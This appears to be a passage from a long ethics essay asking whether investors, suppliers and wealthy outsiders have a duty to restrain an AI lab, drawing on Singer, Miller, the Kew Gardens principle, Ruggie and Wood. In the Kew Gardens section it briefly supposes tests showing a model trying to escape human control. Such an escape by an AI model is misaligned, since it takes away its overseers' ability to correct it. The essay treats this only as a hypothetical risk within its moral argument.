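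Ballivian is right about the word, and capacity as defined earlier also leaves out what an investor would lose by acting. But the examples involve tiny losses compared with a child's life. Suppose only one of two investors needs to act to restrain a lab. A small fund has a capacity of 0.15 and would lose nearly everything by using it, while a technology giant has a capacity of 0.12 and would barely notice the loss. Asking the fund to act because of a difference of 0.03 seems unfair, so the loss must be counted, either in the definition of capacity or in a separate clause like Singer's.

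Miller's other objection was that the capacity principle ignores how the harm arose. If the person who pushed the child into the pond is standing beside it, they should go in first, even if a stranger swims slightly better. A lab's executives have usually created the danger themselves, and they can often stop a release simply by deciding to. Among investors, the one who contributed to the danger may not be the one who can stop it. Suppose one backer spent years pushing the lab to move faster and then lost its board seat, while another acquired a veto last week. Under the capacity principle, the whole duty would fall on the second backer, despite the first one's role in creating the danger.

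### Capacity as one tie among several

Miller's solution was a *connection theory*, which considers all the ties between those who need help and those who might provide it, and assigns remedial responsibility to whoever has the strongest connection. The ties include capacity and shared membership of a community, which for Miller could be a family or a group of colleagues as well as a nation. Dzah lists six ties in the version Miller published in 2007: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility (roughly, responsibility for the results of one's own choices), benefit, community and capacity.

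A strategic backer often has several of these ties, since it helped pay for the lab's work, stands to profit, and can influence what happens next. A passive funder may have contributed and benefited but has almost no capacity to prevent harm, while that capacity is the billionaire's only tie. On Miller's theory, that one tie can be enough when nobody else has a stronger one, so capacity can create a responsibility as well as affect how large it is.

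It is less clear who is responsible when the ties point to different people. Dzah reads Miller as weighing all six equally. But if we simply counted ties, a teacher with ten shares and two ties would be more responsible for stopping a lab than a billionaire with one tie who could actually stop it. The theory needs to account for the strength of each tie, and Miller left much of that to judgement. Brooks also objects that countries that caused suffering could escape the responsibility to relieve it. Similarly, a reckless lab might escape responsibility if its backers were better placed to repair the damage. A sensible reply is that the backer should act now and the lab should pay for it later.

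Iwaki (2024) argues in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* that capacity has a practical advantage as a basis for responsibility. Nobody can work out how much each rich person has contributed to world poverty or gained from it, but it may be much easier to see what each could do about it. For AI investors, contribution is often easier to establish than capacity. Company records show how much each investor put in, whereas capacity depends on what a lab would have done if its backer had behaved differently. Nobody can observe that directly, and a backer that wants to avoid a duty can always claim to have very little influence.

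Iwaki also defends combining the two approaches, arguing that rich people have a responsibility because they can help, and that this responsibility is stronger because they also contribute to the problem and benefit from it. For AI labs, this would mean that both the billionaire and a strategic backer have a duty, but the backer's would be harder to override.

### The Kew Gardens principle

*The Ethical Investor* (1972), by John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann, sets out the version of this view for shareholders. The book grew out of a Yale seminar on what universities should do about the companies whose shares they owned, according to Peat's *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility* (1973). Students were then demanding action over apartheid, pollution and weapons manufacturing.

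The Kew Gardens principle takes its name from the part of New York where a man murdered Kitty Genovese in 1964. Five years later, Time repeated the popular account that 38 people watched the attack and none came to help. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann asked when such bystanders have a duty to deal with a harm they did not cause. They named four conditions: need, proximity, capability and last resort.

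**Need.** The duty is stronger when the threat is more serious. The possible deaths of billions of people would clearly be serious enough, but a backer also has to judge how likely they are. Genovese's neighbours could hear that something was wrong, whereas a backer may have only a risk report and a few experts who disagree about it. METR's reviewers thought the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, so the case for vetoing those models would have been fairly weak. It would be much stronger if tests showed a later model trying to escape human control. A backer doesn't need to be certain of the danger before acting, just as a neighbour who smells smoke doesn't need to see flames before calling the fire brigade.

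Proximity is mainly about knowledge. A neighbour who hears a scream is closer to the emergency, in this sense, than someone asleep next door. Miller's duty of rescue normally requires physical closeness, but the Kew Gardens principle can apply to a backer on another continent. A backer with a veto often receives information that the public never sees. It still counts as close if it leaves the board papers unread, because proximity also covers what someone in its position could be expected to know.

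**Capability.** The bystander must be able to do something useful without taking an unreasonable risk. A neighbour who was afraid to confront a man with a knife could still phone the police. For a backer, capability depends on what the veto covers. A backer that can veto a dangerous release can prevent harm directly. A backer that can veto only new debt has to act indirectly, and might refuse to approve a loan until the lab agrees to more safety testing. If the veto is useless, the backer should look for another way to help, such as warning the other directors.

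**Last resort.** The duty grows as it becomes less likely that anyone else will help. This is the hardest condition to apply to a lab, because its executives, its other backers and the government might all be able to act. A backer has little to do if a regulator is about to block the release. But everyone may be waiting for someone else to act. Experiments by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, described in Time, suggested that people's concern for others often gives way to social pressure, particularly in groups. A backer that hears nothing from the other investors should ask whether they have dealt with the problem rather than assume they have.

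Last resort is also better understood to mean that a backer should act once it has good reason to think that others won't act in time. It can't mean waiting until everyone else has refused. A backer with a veto may well be the last one able to stop a release the night before, but six months earlier it might have persuaded the lab to change its plans with much less disruption.

Peat, who was unimpressed by the principle, paraphrased it as telling people to do whatever they can when nobody else will, "no matter how futile the effort may appear". His paraphrase misrepresents the capability condition, which excuses people who can do nothing useful. His better complaint was that the book relied on a metaphor without asking what it means to be an investor. The neighbours happened to live near the attack, while a backer chose to invest and negotiated for its veto. This difference makes the backer's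 duty easier to defend, but it also suggests that the duty depends partly on something besides ability.

The story behind the name was also largely wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, found no evidence that 38 people had watched the murder and done nothing. They call the story a modern parable, the opposite of the good Samaritan. The principle doesn't depend on the story being true, because an imaginary neighbour who hears a murder and ignores it would still be doing something wrong. The evidence that groups can discourage people from helping comes from experiments, not the murder.

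### A separate duty for every shareholder

*The Ethical Investor* also makes a claim about shareholders that doesn't depend on the four conditions. Mundheim explains in *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations* that the book gives every company a duty not to cause "social injury", meaning harm to consumers, employees or other people. Every shareholder then has a "moral minimum" responsibility to do whatever they can to prevent or correct such injury by their company, because they own part of it.

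The two ideas give different results:

| Who | Kew Gardens principle | Moral minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Backer with shares and a useful veto | Has a duty if the need is serious and others won't act | Has a duty as a shareholder |
| Teacher with ten shares | Usually has no duty, for lack of capability | Has a duty, though perhaps only to vote or write |
| Cloud company with no shares in the lab | Has a duty if it could safely prevent the harm | Has no duty as a shareholder |
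| Billionaire with no stake | Has a duty if a phone call would work | Has no duty |

A company that both supplies a lab and owns part of it could have a duty under either idea, but for different reasons. Under the book's guidelines, merely doing business with a harmful company does not count as social injury. The cloud company's supply contract therefore wouldn't create a duty under the moral minimum, even though the contract might be the company's best means of preventing harm.

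The guidelines also limit what universities should do. Mundheim reports that a university should normally wait for another shareholder to raise an issue. It should start formal action only if the injury is grave and nobody else has taken effective steps, which is close to the last-resort condition. The book's first hypothetical case is a company that legally pollutes rivers. Cleaning up alone would put the company at a disadvantage, so its shareholders should encourage it to lead an industry-wide effort. The same advice would suit an investor whose lab says it can't slow down unless its rivals do.

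Much of the harm from AI is only a possibility, unlike the harm in the river case. Exposing people to a serious risk can wrong them even if they are never hurt, so it seems too narrow to say that a lab which has not hurt anyone has caused no social injury. A backer might argue this because Mundheim describes the book's analysis as focusing on harm from a company's present activities. The Kew Gardens principle avoids the problem because it is about preventing a harm before it is complete.

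### Gunnemyr's outsiders

Young thinks participation determines who has a responsibility, while power helps determine what they should do. Gunnemyr argues that people who take no part can be responsible too. His main case, borrowed from McKeown, is the sale of teenage girls to brothels in Thailand, where they must work until the owner decides that they have repaid their purchase price with interest. Suppose some outsiders have never bought sex, own no brothel and did nothing to spread the attitudes that support the trade. They could still weaken it, without significant sacrifice, by reducing demand and improving the incomes of poor families. Gunnemyr thinks they clearly have a responsibility to do so.

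McKeown replied to cases like this by saying that the global economy connects everyone to everyone else. Gunnemyr finds it odd that buying bread at a supermarket should make someone responsible for brothels in Thailand. He also describes a community of scientists who have lived for years without contact with the global economy. They invent something that would greatly improve conditions in garment factories, and they could share it with little sacrifice. In another case, researchers discover an injustice on a remote island that has no link to their own economy, and they could help end it. Both groups seem to have a responsibility to help, although neither takes part in the injustice.

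There is also a practical argument for this view. The customers and owners of the brothels are unlikely to reform them because they benefit from them. If only participants are responsible, the injustice may continue. The same could happen at a lab whose executives and backers all profit from developing AI quickly.

These cases are persuasive, but Gunnemyr has removed almost every possible objection from them. The outsiders know what would work and can do it with little sacrifice, and the island researchers even arrange for experts to make sure they respect the islanders' sovereignty. A backer rarely has such a clear choice. The cases support a duty for people who can safely prevent a serious harm, but not for everyone with some power over it.

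Young could also accept that the outsiders have a duty but deny that it is the kind she described. They might have a humanitarian duty to help, while participants have a responsibility of justice to change a process they sustain. This reply protects her theory, but it still gives the billionaire a duty to make the phone call.

### Whether capacity can matter only after someone is responsible

Gunnemyr's more theoretical objection to Young is that capacity can't be the most important factor in deciding what people should do if it is irrelevant to who should do it. He argues that all four of her parameters are really about capacity, even interest, because the garment workers' inside knowledge helps bring about change. He sees no satisfying explanation for why capacity should count only once someone is already responsible.

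A fact can affect how much people owe without determining who owes it. For example, income largely determines how much tax a resident pays, but a rich foreigner with no connection to the country owes it no tax. Gunnemyr could reply that governments look at income to share a burden fairly, while Young wanted powerful people to act because they could achieve more. That reason seems to apply to powerful outsiders too.

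But that kind of reason can also be limited to people who already have a responsibility. A hospital may give a difficult operation to its best surgeon because the patient is then most likely to survive. It doesn't follow that an even better surgeon at another hospital has a duty to perform it. The hospital is choosing among surgeons who already have a responsibility to its patients. Young can say that she was likewise choosing among participants in an injustice, so her position is consistent and Gunnemyr's argument doesn't refute it.

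Now suppose the hospital's own surgeons all refuse to operate, and the outsider is visiting the building. Most people would expect the visitor to help if they safely could. This case meets the last-resort condition, and it is the best case for treating the ability to prevent harm as a source of duty. People with closer ties to a harm should usually act first, but their refusal doesn't leave everyone else free to do nothing. A strategic backer's ability to restrain a lab could therefore create a duty by itself if the lab's managers had failed to deal with a serious danger and nobody else was likely to.

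### How far the duty would reach

If being able to prevent harm is enough to create a duty, the duty isn't limited to investors. A chip supplier that could halt a lab's next training run would have one even if it owned no shares. So might the companies that make the supplier's manufacturing equipment, and the electricity company that powers the lab's data centre. This is less absurd than it may sound, because the burdens and harms of intervening rule out a duty in most cases. An electricity company that cut off a data centre on a hunch could break the law and harm other customers, without knowing whether it had prevented anything. But if there were clear evidence that a model was about to help someone release a plague, it would be stranger to deny that the company had any duty than to accept that it had one.

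Governments can usually do more than any investor to prevent harm. A government can make rules for every lab in its territory, which reduces the danger that a rival will take over a restrained lab's work. On the capacity principle, governments should bear much of the responsibility, and an investor's duty would be greatest where governments were unable or unwilling to act. John Ruggie, who led the United Nations' work on business and human rights, objected that this could encourage governments to neglect their own duties. An investor's responsibilities could also change after an election.

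Wealthy strangers are a harder case because they can often buy power they don't yet have. Suppose a billionaire could spend $1 billion to buy and close a small lab, and that this would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points. On average, that would save 80,000 lives. A charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save 200,000 with the same money. Under Singer's exception for comparable sacrifices, the billionaire would have no duty to buy the lab, though they would have a strong duty to give the money to the charity. Different figures could reverse the answer.

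Miller thinks people have no duty to put themselves where they might have to rescue someone. He thinks a person who deliberately avoids such places has a bad character but violates nobody's rights. However, someone who handcuffs themselves to a tree to avoid saving a person who is already in danger does act wrongly. An investor that declines a board seat when it first buys shares is more like the person who avoids places where they might have to attempt a rescue. One that gives up its veto after reading an alarming safety report is like the person who handcuffs themselves to the tree. Singer would see less difference between the two investors, since both could have prevented harm.

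Miller also thinks that when several people could act, the duty belongs first to the group, which must divide the work fairly. If Ben and Charles borrow Mary's car and damage it, each owes half the repair bill, and Charles doesn't have to pay Ben's half if Ben refuses. Miller thinks a bystander who tries and fails to organise a rescue likewise has no duty of justice to carry it out alone, although they have a strong reason to and may have a humanitarian duty. That limit is reasonable for a repair bill, but it is much harder to accept for a supplier that could still stop a catastrophe after every other supplier had refused, because the people who would die had no part in the dispute over fair shares.

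## The view that ability alone creates no duty

The political scientist John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011, was asked to decide whether a company's influence over others makes it responsible for what they do. He concluded that influence alone does not. His reasons apply fairly directly to a cloud company or large shareholder that could restrain an AI lab.

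### "Can implies ought"

When Ruggie started, people often described a company's responsibilities in terms of its *sphere of influence*. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, had introduced the idea in 2000. The usual diagram was a set of circles with employees in the middle, and suppliers, the marketplace, local communities and governments further out. A company's influence, and presumably its responsibility, declined towards the edge. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft rules that would have required companies to protect and promote human rights throughout their spheres.

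*Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"* (Ruggie, 2008) distinguishes two meanings of "influence". One is *impact*, where a company's own activities or relationships cause harm. The other is *leverage* over someone else who is causing harm or could prevent it. A factory that poisons a river has an impact, while a bank that could persuade the factory's owner to install a filter has leverage.

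Ruggie held companies responsible for their impacts. He wrote that making them responsible wherever they have leverage would require assuming that "can implies ought", and would make them answer for harms they had not contributed to. He had no objection to companies using their leverage voluntarily, but he rejected "attributing responsibility to them on that basis alone".

The legal scholar Stepan Wood disagrees with Ruggie on much else but accepts that ability alone creates no duty. In *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* (2012), he imagines a prosperous Canadian company with no operations, suppliers, shareholders or customers in Cambodia. If ability were enough, the company would have to help Cambodian children simply because it could.

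Singer might accept that conclusion. Other defenders of the capacity view can avoid it, because they don't claim that every ability creates a duty. The Kew Gardens principle, for example, also requires that the need is serious, that the person is somewhat close to the problem, and that nobody else is likely to help. Ruggie was criticising a general rule for all companies and all human rights, which is much broader than a duty to prevent mass death when nobody else will.

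In his 2010 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he even accepted that natural disasters and public health emergencies may give "compelling reasons for any social actor with capacity to contribute temporarily". He called such help reasonable and desirable, but did not call it a responsibility. The imminent release of a model that could help someone start a plague would be close to such an emergency, but years of routine oversight of a lab would not be.

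### Nobody elected the investors

Ruggie also thought a capacity rule would give companies a role they have no right to. In his interim report to the UN Commission on Human Rights (2006), he objected that corporations "are not democratic public interest institutions" and that governments might become less answerable to their citizens if corporations took on government duties. His 2010 report described a large, profitable company in a small, poor country. If the company's duties grew with its capacity, it could end up providing more and more public services, which would reduce the government's incentive to learn to provide them.

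A large technology company that decided which AI models were too dangerous would be deciding how much risk the public bears and which benefits it goes without. Suppose a supplier cuts off a lab because the supplier's executives think the lab's next model is unsafe. If they are wrong, patients may wait longer for a new treatment, and those patients can't vote the executives out. The executives may also have mixed motives. Google invests in Anthropic and develops frontier models of its own, so a duty to hold Anthropic back could also serve Google's commercial interests.

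Wood (2010), in *In Defence of the Sphere of Influence*, replies that a duty to use influence responsibly would rule out irresponsible meddling by definition. He adds that if companies can't be trusted to use their influence responsibly, the whole idea of corporate social responsibility is in doubt. This answers the worry about motives but not the one about authority, because even a well-meaning executive who makes the right decision is unelected.

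A more persuasive reply is that nobody elected the lab's executives either. Where no law covers the release of a model, a private company will make the decision either way, and a backer's veto at least gives the public a second chance to avoid a mistake. The objection is stronger when a regulator has examined the model and approved it, because the backer would then be overriding a public decision. The objection also affects how a backer should act. For example, a worried supplier could take its evidence to the government before cutting off a lab's chips.

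Legitimacy is a problem for every powerful backer, including one that helped create the danger. But a backer that has contributed to the danger can often stop contributing, which requires little authority over anyone else.

### Gaming the rule

Ruggie also worried about manipulation. If companies had to act whenever governments didn't, a government could neglect its duties and wait for public pressure to fall on a company. In *Comment on FIDH Position Paper*, he predicted "endless strategic gaming" by both governments and companies. The simplest way for an investor to game such a rule would be to avoid acquiring power. If a veto brings a duty and non-voting shares don't, an investor who wants no duties will choose the non-voting shares, leaving one fewer outsider able to stop the lab.

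American law once had something close to a capacity rule for lenders. In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp.* (1990), a federal appeals court held that a lender could be liable for cleaning up a borrower's hazardous waste if it took part in the borrower's financial management to a degree that indicated a capacity to influence how the borrower treated the waste. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the lender didn't need to have managed the business day to day or made any decisions about waste. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, a study of lender liability, puts the average cost of a full cleanup in 1995 at $30 million. A cautious bank therefore had a reason to stay out of its borrowers' affairs, even when its advice might have prevented a spill.

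Congress abandoned the test in 1996. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *Limits on Lender and Fiduciary Liability* that a lender is now liable only if it participates in running the site, and that the capacity to influence decisions is not enough. But this rule has a similar flaw, since a bank that could prevent a spill avoids liability as long as it doesn't get involved.

Opinio Juris' *Vedanta v. Lungowe Symposium* (2019) makes the same complaint about an English case over pollution from a Zambian copper mine. In that case, a parent company's duty of care depended on how closely it supervised its subsidiary, so a parent was safest if it had few group-wide policies and did little to enforce them. Neither rule makes capacity the test for a duty. Investors could also game a contribution rule, for instance by investing in the lab through a fund.

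Wood replies that governments have no less of a duty when companies have duties too. He thinks only the most unscrupulous governments would use companies' duties as an excuse to neglect their own, and that those governments would neglect them anyway. He is probably too optimistic. A government competing for AI investment might put off regulation without feeling unscrupulous, especially if a lab's backers seemed to be handling the problem.

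Bad incentives are a reason not to adopt a rule, but they don't show that the moral claim behind it is false. Some people may avoid first-aid training so that nobody will ask them for help, but that doesn't mean trained people are allowed to walk past an accident.

### Sorell's three reasons

In *Business and Human Rights*, the philosopher Tom Sorell (2004) argued that wealth and power are means of meeting obligations but do not create them. Wood summarises his three reasons and finds them convincing.

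A company can meet many of its obligations without being rich or powerful. A corner shop can pay its staff what it promised them. Likewise, an investor with no vote can refrain from urging a lab to skip its safety tests.

Sorell's second reason is that the danger a company poses doesn't depend on its wealth. Some industries and places carry much higher risks to human rights, and companies working there have greater obligations whatever their size. A small fund backing a lab whose models design viruses may therefore have greater obligations than a large fund whose only AI investment is in a company that makes chatbots for shops.

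Finally, if a company's obligations depended on its fortunes, a small firm with thin profit margins could neglect its workers' safety without blame, and a huge company could lose its obligations after a few bad years. Sorell thought that a declining company keeps its obligations but becomes less able to meet them.

These reasons show that many obligations don't come from power, but not that none do. Promises create duties even though people also have duties they never promised to perform. The second reason is also a stronger objection to basing duties on wealth than to basing them on capacity. A small fund with a veto over releases may have a great deal of capacity, while a very large investor with non-voting shares and no supply contract may have very little.

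The point about declining companies is harder to answer. Suppose a backer loses its board seat when new investors arrive. If its duty came only from its power to restrain the lab, it would lose most of that duty too. Yet it still seems to owe something, such as telling the new directors what it knows about the lab's safety problems. The capacity view can explain part of this, because the backer can still contact the directors. It has more trouble explaining why a former board member should feel more obliged to do so than an outsider who has the same information and can reach them just as easily.

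Sorell thought companies could have duties of rescue. In one of his examples, a company learns that the local military is threatening people's lives nearby, and he thought it could have an obligation to help even if it was "in no way responsible for the emergency". He compared a company that invests in a country to a permanent resident, because it usually knows about the abuses before it arrives and can't simply leave as a tourist can. A backer with money tied up in a lab for years is in a similar position. Sorell's view is therefore closer to the Kew Gardens principle than it first appears, because he thought power could create an obligation when combined with an urgent need, though not by itself.

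### Duties that come from what an investor has done

If a backer's duty doesn't come from power, the obvious alternative is that it comes from contribution. On the contribution view, people have duties concerning a harm because they helped cause it. This fits the ordinary belief that people are responsible for the results of their own actions. It also limits responsibility, since the billionaire with no stake has contributed nothing and so has no duty to make the phone call.

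A contribution to harm can be indirect. In Wood's example, a company insists on prices so low that a supplier makes its staff work unpaid overtime. The supplier makes the decision, but the buyer helped bring it about. The buyer's responsibility depends on how much it contributed and how culpable it was. Someone who recklessly risks a harm is usually more to blame than someone who causes it by an honest mistake.

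Investors in AI labs don't intend a catastrophe. They want useful products and a profit. A traditional principle called the *doctrine of double effect* covers actions with harmful side effects that the agent foresees but doesn't intend. As Wood describes it, such an action is permissible only if:

- its main goal is legitimate
- the harm is neither part of that goal nor a means to it
- the agent tries to prevent or minimise the harm
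- no alternative would do less harm.

Someone who funds a lab because of its medical research could easily meet the first two conditions. They would still have to try to reduce the risk, and they would fail the last condition if a safer lab were doing equally good research and needed the money.

A strictly causal version of the contribution view would hardly apply to a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but its defenders can solve this by counting the culpable creation of a risk as a contribution. Omissions are a harder problem. Wood argued in 2010 that a company contributes to a business partner's abuses if it could use its influence to prevent them and deliberately chooses not to. If every such omission counted, even the billionaire would have contributed to the release by not using the phone. The contribution view would then be no different from the capacity view, because anyone who could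 have prevented a harm would have contributed to it by failing to.

Wood limited his claim to companies that already have a relationship with the abuser. A sceptic could be stricter and count an omission only if it encourages the people doing the harm. For example, if a lab's largest backer says nothing during a board meeting about failed safety tests, the other directors may conclude that the failures are acceptable. This stricter test has some legal precedent. Ruggie's April 2008 report to the UN Human Rights Council noted that silence is unlikely to make a company legally liable, but that individuals have been liable for omissions that legitimised or encouraged an abuse.

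The greatest difficulty for the contribution view is Singer's drowning child, because the passer-by must help despite having contributed nothing to the danger. Most contribution theorists would probably make an exception for rescues, but they then need to explain why it doesn't cover a billionaire who could save far more people. They can limit the exception to sudden emergencies in which one person is clearly placed to help. That excludes most of what happens at an AI lab, but it might not exclude a dangerous release that is about to happen.

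### Leaving social judgments to law and politics

Other sceptics think investors should not make these judgments. In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman wrote that a corporate manager "is the agent of the individuals who own the corporation". He thought managers should generally try to make money for the owners within the rules, and that governments should set those rules.

Mundheim's 1972 review of *The Ethical Investor* raised a related worry about shareholders. He observed that when a large public company puts a social goal ahead of profit, the people responsible rarely own most of the shares. They are usually the managers, or else a minority of shareholders who pressure the managers until they give in. Mundheim cited Dow Chemical, whose managers appeared to have kept making napalm, despite business reasons to stop, because they thought it was morally and politically right. The shareholders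 who campaigned against napalm were another minority with a different opinion.

Mundheim suggested that it might be better for people in business to leave social judgments to the political process, except in small matters such as modest gifts to charity. The public would then know whom to hold accountable. He also doubted that "social injury" had clear limits. A critic might accuse a cosmetics company of causing it by using resources that could have gone to necessities.

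Investors in AI labs could easily have the same kind of dispute. One might want to delay a model because it could help terrorists, while another might think the resulting delay to new medicines would do more harm. Neither would have a better claim to speak for the public.

But Mundheim also saw drawbacks to leaving everything to government. Society has too many problems for regulation to cover them all, rules are often rigid, and businesses may have too much influence over the people who write them. He thought private responsibility could encourage a healthy variety of approaches, and that the political process could take over if a problem became serious enough. That safeguard works for river pollution, which usually gets worse slowly enough for a legislature to respond, but it might not work for an AI system that causes a catastrophe soon after its release.

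His worry about minorities also applies less to a veto that the other investors accepted when they signed the contract. They may dislike how the backer uses it, but they can't complain that the backer had no right to it.

Friedman's claim about managers can even be used to argue that shareholders have more responsibility. In *The Ethics of Shareholding*, a 2001 presidential address, the philosopher Bruce Langtry argued that a company's board acts on behalf of every shareholder, so if the company persistently does wrong, it does so on their behalf. Small investors can't stop the wrongdoing, but they can choose not to buy the shares, and then it isn't done on their behalf. Langtry concluded that it is wrong to buy shares in a company that is behaving badly unless the buyer is able and willing to stop it.

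In Langtry's argument, power can make it permissible for an investor to buy shares that a less powerful investor ought to avoid, provided that the more powerful investor uses that power. The duty comes from authorising the board, so someone with no shares doesn't have it. It is less clear whether holders of non-voting shares have it, because Langtry traces the board's authority partly to shareholders' ability to elect and remove directors. His argument applies only to companies engaged in sustained wrongdoing, which may not include a lab that takes reasonable precautions and poses little risk.

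### What power adds to contribution

The sceptics have a strong case that the billionaire has no duty, but a much weaker one for excusing strategic backers. These investors have often funded a lab's work, and some have also supplied its computing power. Under the contribution view, they may therefore have a duty that doesn't depend on their ability to restrain the lab.

Ruggie's account of complicity, by which he meant knowingly contributing to someone else's abuse of human rights, helps to explain why. In the April 2008 report, he warned that ordinary business activities could make a company complicit if it knew, or should have known, that they contributed to the abuse. Fulfilling a contract or obeying national law would not guarantee a defence. Ruggie was writing about human rights abuses, including international crimes, and releasing a risky model may be neither. But the moral point still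 applies to a supplier that reads a lab's alarming test results and keeps delivering chips, because it is knowingly contributing to the risk.

The supplier also can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't control the lab. Ruggie considered limiting responsibility to what a company controls or directly causes, but rejected this because companies could then ignore their indirect contributions to abuse. His later UN Guiding Principles went further, and Wood drew on them when he defended leverage as a source of responsibility.

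Sceptics and defenders of the capacity view can therefore agree that many strategic backers have duties. They are more likely to disagree when an investor has power without having contributed much. For example, an investor who buys a large block of shares from an earlier backer, and acquires a board seat with it, has considerable power but has given the lab no money. A contribution theorist could say that the buyer indirectly helps the lab by supporting its share price, but that is a much smaller contribution than paying for its chips.

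We can test whether power matters in its own right by comparing companies that contribute equally to a lab but have different amounts of power over it. Power and contribution are hard to separate in computing supply, because the same contract can be both a supplier's contribution and the source of its power. But suppose two suppliers deliver the same number of chips to a lab on the same terms, and the lab could replace the first within a week but the second only after a year. Their contributions are equal, but the second has far more power. If the second ought to do more to restrain the lab, then power matters in addition to contribution.

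That would not prove that power can create a duty. Sorell could say that both suppliers have a duty because they supplied the chips, and that one has better means of meeting it. Power would then only affect how much the duty requires of each supplier. To test whether power can also create a duty, we have to consider someone who has contributed nothing, such as the billionaire. If the billionaire still ought to make the call, then power can create a duty on its own.

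## The view that leverage binds those already connected to the harm

In his 2012 article, Stepan Wood argues that a company's leverage can create a duty if the company already has a significant connection to the people doing the harm or to their victims. He agrees with Ruggie that a company has no duty to prevent a harm merely because it could, but he thinks Ruggie was wrong to conclude, at first, that leverage creates no responsibility at all. On Wood's view, a cloud company that supplies a dangerous lab could have a duty that a billionaire with no stake in the lab lacks, even if the company contributed nothing to the danger.

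### Four types of responsibility

Wood starts from Ruggie's distinction between a company's own impact and its leverage over others. He combines this with a distinction between negative responsibilities, which concern harm, and positive ones, which concern doing good.

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact-based** | Avoid contributing to harm | Contribute to good results |
| **Leverage-based** | Use leverage to prevent or reduce harm by others, even without having contributed to it | Use leverage to increase the good that others do |

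An investor that urges a lab to skip its safety tests fails its impact-based negative responsibility. If the lab decides on its own to skip the tests, an investor that could have objected but stayed silent may fail its leverage-based negative responsibility. Paying for safety research would be a positive impact, and persuading the lab to share its safety research with rivals would be a positive use of leverage. Wood accepts all four types of responsibility, although he doesn't try to defend the positive ones in full. Negative responsibilities can still require action. For example, an investor may have to hire experts to find out whether a lab's tests are any good.

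Wood accepts that companies are responsible for their impacts, but he doesn't think that is enough. Many social harms come from so many interacting decisions that nobody can work out who contributed what. If responsibility always required a contribution, nobody would be responsible for those harms. He also points out that people can be responsible without contributing to a harm, as parents are for what their children do and captains are for the safety of their ships. These examples show that contribution isn't always necessary, but not that a business relationship can replace it, because parents and captains have well-defined roles and a lab's supplier may not.

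### Why a relationship lowers the thresholds

Wood's main example of ability creating a duty is rescue. A stranger normally has a duty to rescue someone only if the need is urgent and the stranger has both the ability and the opportunity to help without much sacrifice. For example, someone with first-aid training has the ability to treat the victims of a road accident, but has the opportunity only if present when it happens.

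Wood thinks companies can have duties of rescue too, but he finds these too narrow for his purposes, because they apply only in emergencies, and too broad, because they can bind anyone in the world. The strict conditions make sense for a duty that could fall on any passer-by. If a duty falls only on companies that already have a relationship with the people involved, Wood argues, it can apply in less extreme circumstances and require more. Ordinary morality works similarly. Most people would take a day off work to drive a close friend to hospital for an operation, but few would think they owed that to a stranger.

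| | Stranger's duty to rescue | Connected company's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Being in the right place at the right time | A relationship with the victim or wrongdoer, or a harm relevant to the company's business |
| Ability | A high chance of success, and on some views being the only person who can help | An appreciable contribution, alone or with others |
| Cost | Small | Modest, but higher for companies with a closer connection or more ability |
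| Threat | Immediate danger to life, liberty or another basic interest | A substantial threat to any human right |

### Wood's four criteria

A company has a morally significant connection to a harm if it has a strong relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or if the harm is strongly relevant to its activities, products or services. If the police kill a long-serving employee for political activities unrelated to work, the employer is connected through its relationship with the employee. If children sniff glue to get high, the manufacturer is connected through its product, even if it has never dealt with the children. Several weak connections can also add up to a significant one.

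The criterion excludes many harms, even in countries where a company operates. Wood considers a Norwegian oil company that operates in Nigeria, where a court in another part of the country sentences a young woman to death by stoning. He thinks the company has no responsibility to protest if it does no business there, it has no relationship with anyone in the case, and the case has nothing to do with oil.

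On this view, a company must be able to make an appreciable difference, but it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem alone or quickly. Wood discusses a case in which customers in a bar watched a rape and did nothing. He argues that even if no customer could have stopped it alone, each had a duty to try to get the others to act. By the same reasoning, a supplier that provides a third of a lab's computing power can't excuse itself by saying that the lab would manage without it, unless it has asked the other suppliers to act with it.

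Some writers on business ethics think a company has no duty of rescue if helping would significantly reduce its earnings. Wood thinks this is too lenient for a company closely connected to the harm. He also rejects the view that a rescuer must make any sacrifice it can survive. He borrows a test from the philosopher James Griffin, who limited the required sacrifice to what is "within the capacities of the sort of persons we should want there to be".

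That test doesn't produce a figure, but Wood does say that a leverage-based duty can never force a company out of business. The duty not to cause or contribute to harm has no such limit, and Wood thinks a company must close if that is the only way it can avoid doing harm.

**The threat must be substantial.** It need not be an emergency and can be to any human right, so a lab's misuse of private data could meet this criterion, as could a possible catastrophe. A worse threat makes the duty stronger.

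### A duty to try, which comes in degrees

Wood argues that a company with leverage has a duty to make reasonable efforts, and that it can meet this duty even if the efforts fail. The argument relies on the principle that "ought implies can". A company cannot guarantee what another company will do, so it can't have a duty to guarantee it, but it can raise concerns, offer help, or organise others.

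The duty comes in degrees because each criterion does. It gets stronger as the connection, the company's leverage and the threat increase, and weaker as the burden of acting grows. Wood admits that the line between a weak duty and no duty is vague and partly arbitrary, but replies that people routinely apply vague standards in negligence law, financial disclosure and environmental assessment. This is fair, but those fields have courts, regulators and long records of past decisions to make the standards more precise. An investor worried about an AI model has very little of this to go on, and may be tempted to treat one polite letter as a reasonable effort.

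### The UN Guiding Principles

Ruggie presented his final framework, the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, in March 2011, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed it that June. The Principles cover companies of every size and are not legally binding. They include a limited version of the responsibility that Wood defends.

Principle 13 of the United Nations text requires companies to "avoid causing or contributing to adverse human rights impacts through their own activities". They must also try to prevent or reduce harm by a business partner if it is "directly linked" to their own operations, products or services, even when they did nothing to bring it about.

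Under Principle 19, what the company should do depends on how it is involved and on "the extent of its leverage in addressing the adverse impact". This principle, the official commentary and Principle 22, on remedies, together produce three levels of responsibility, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
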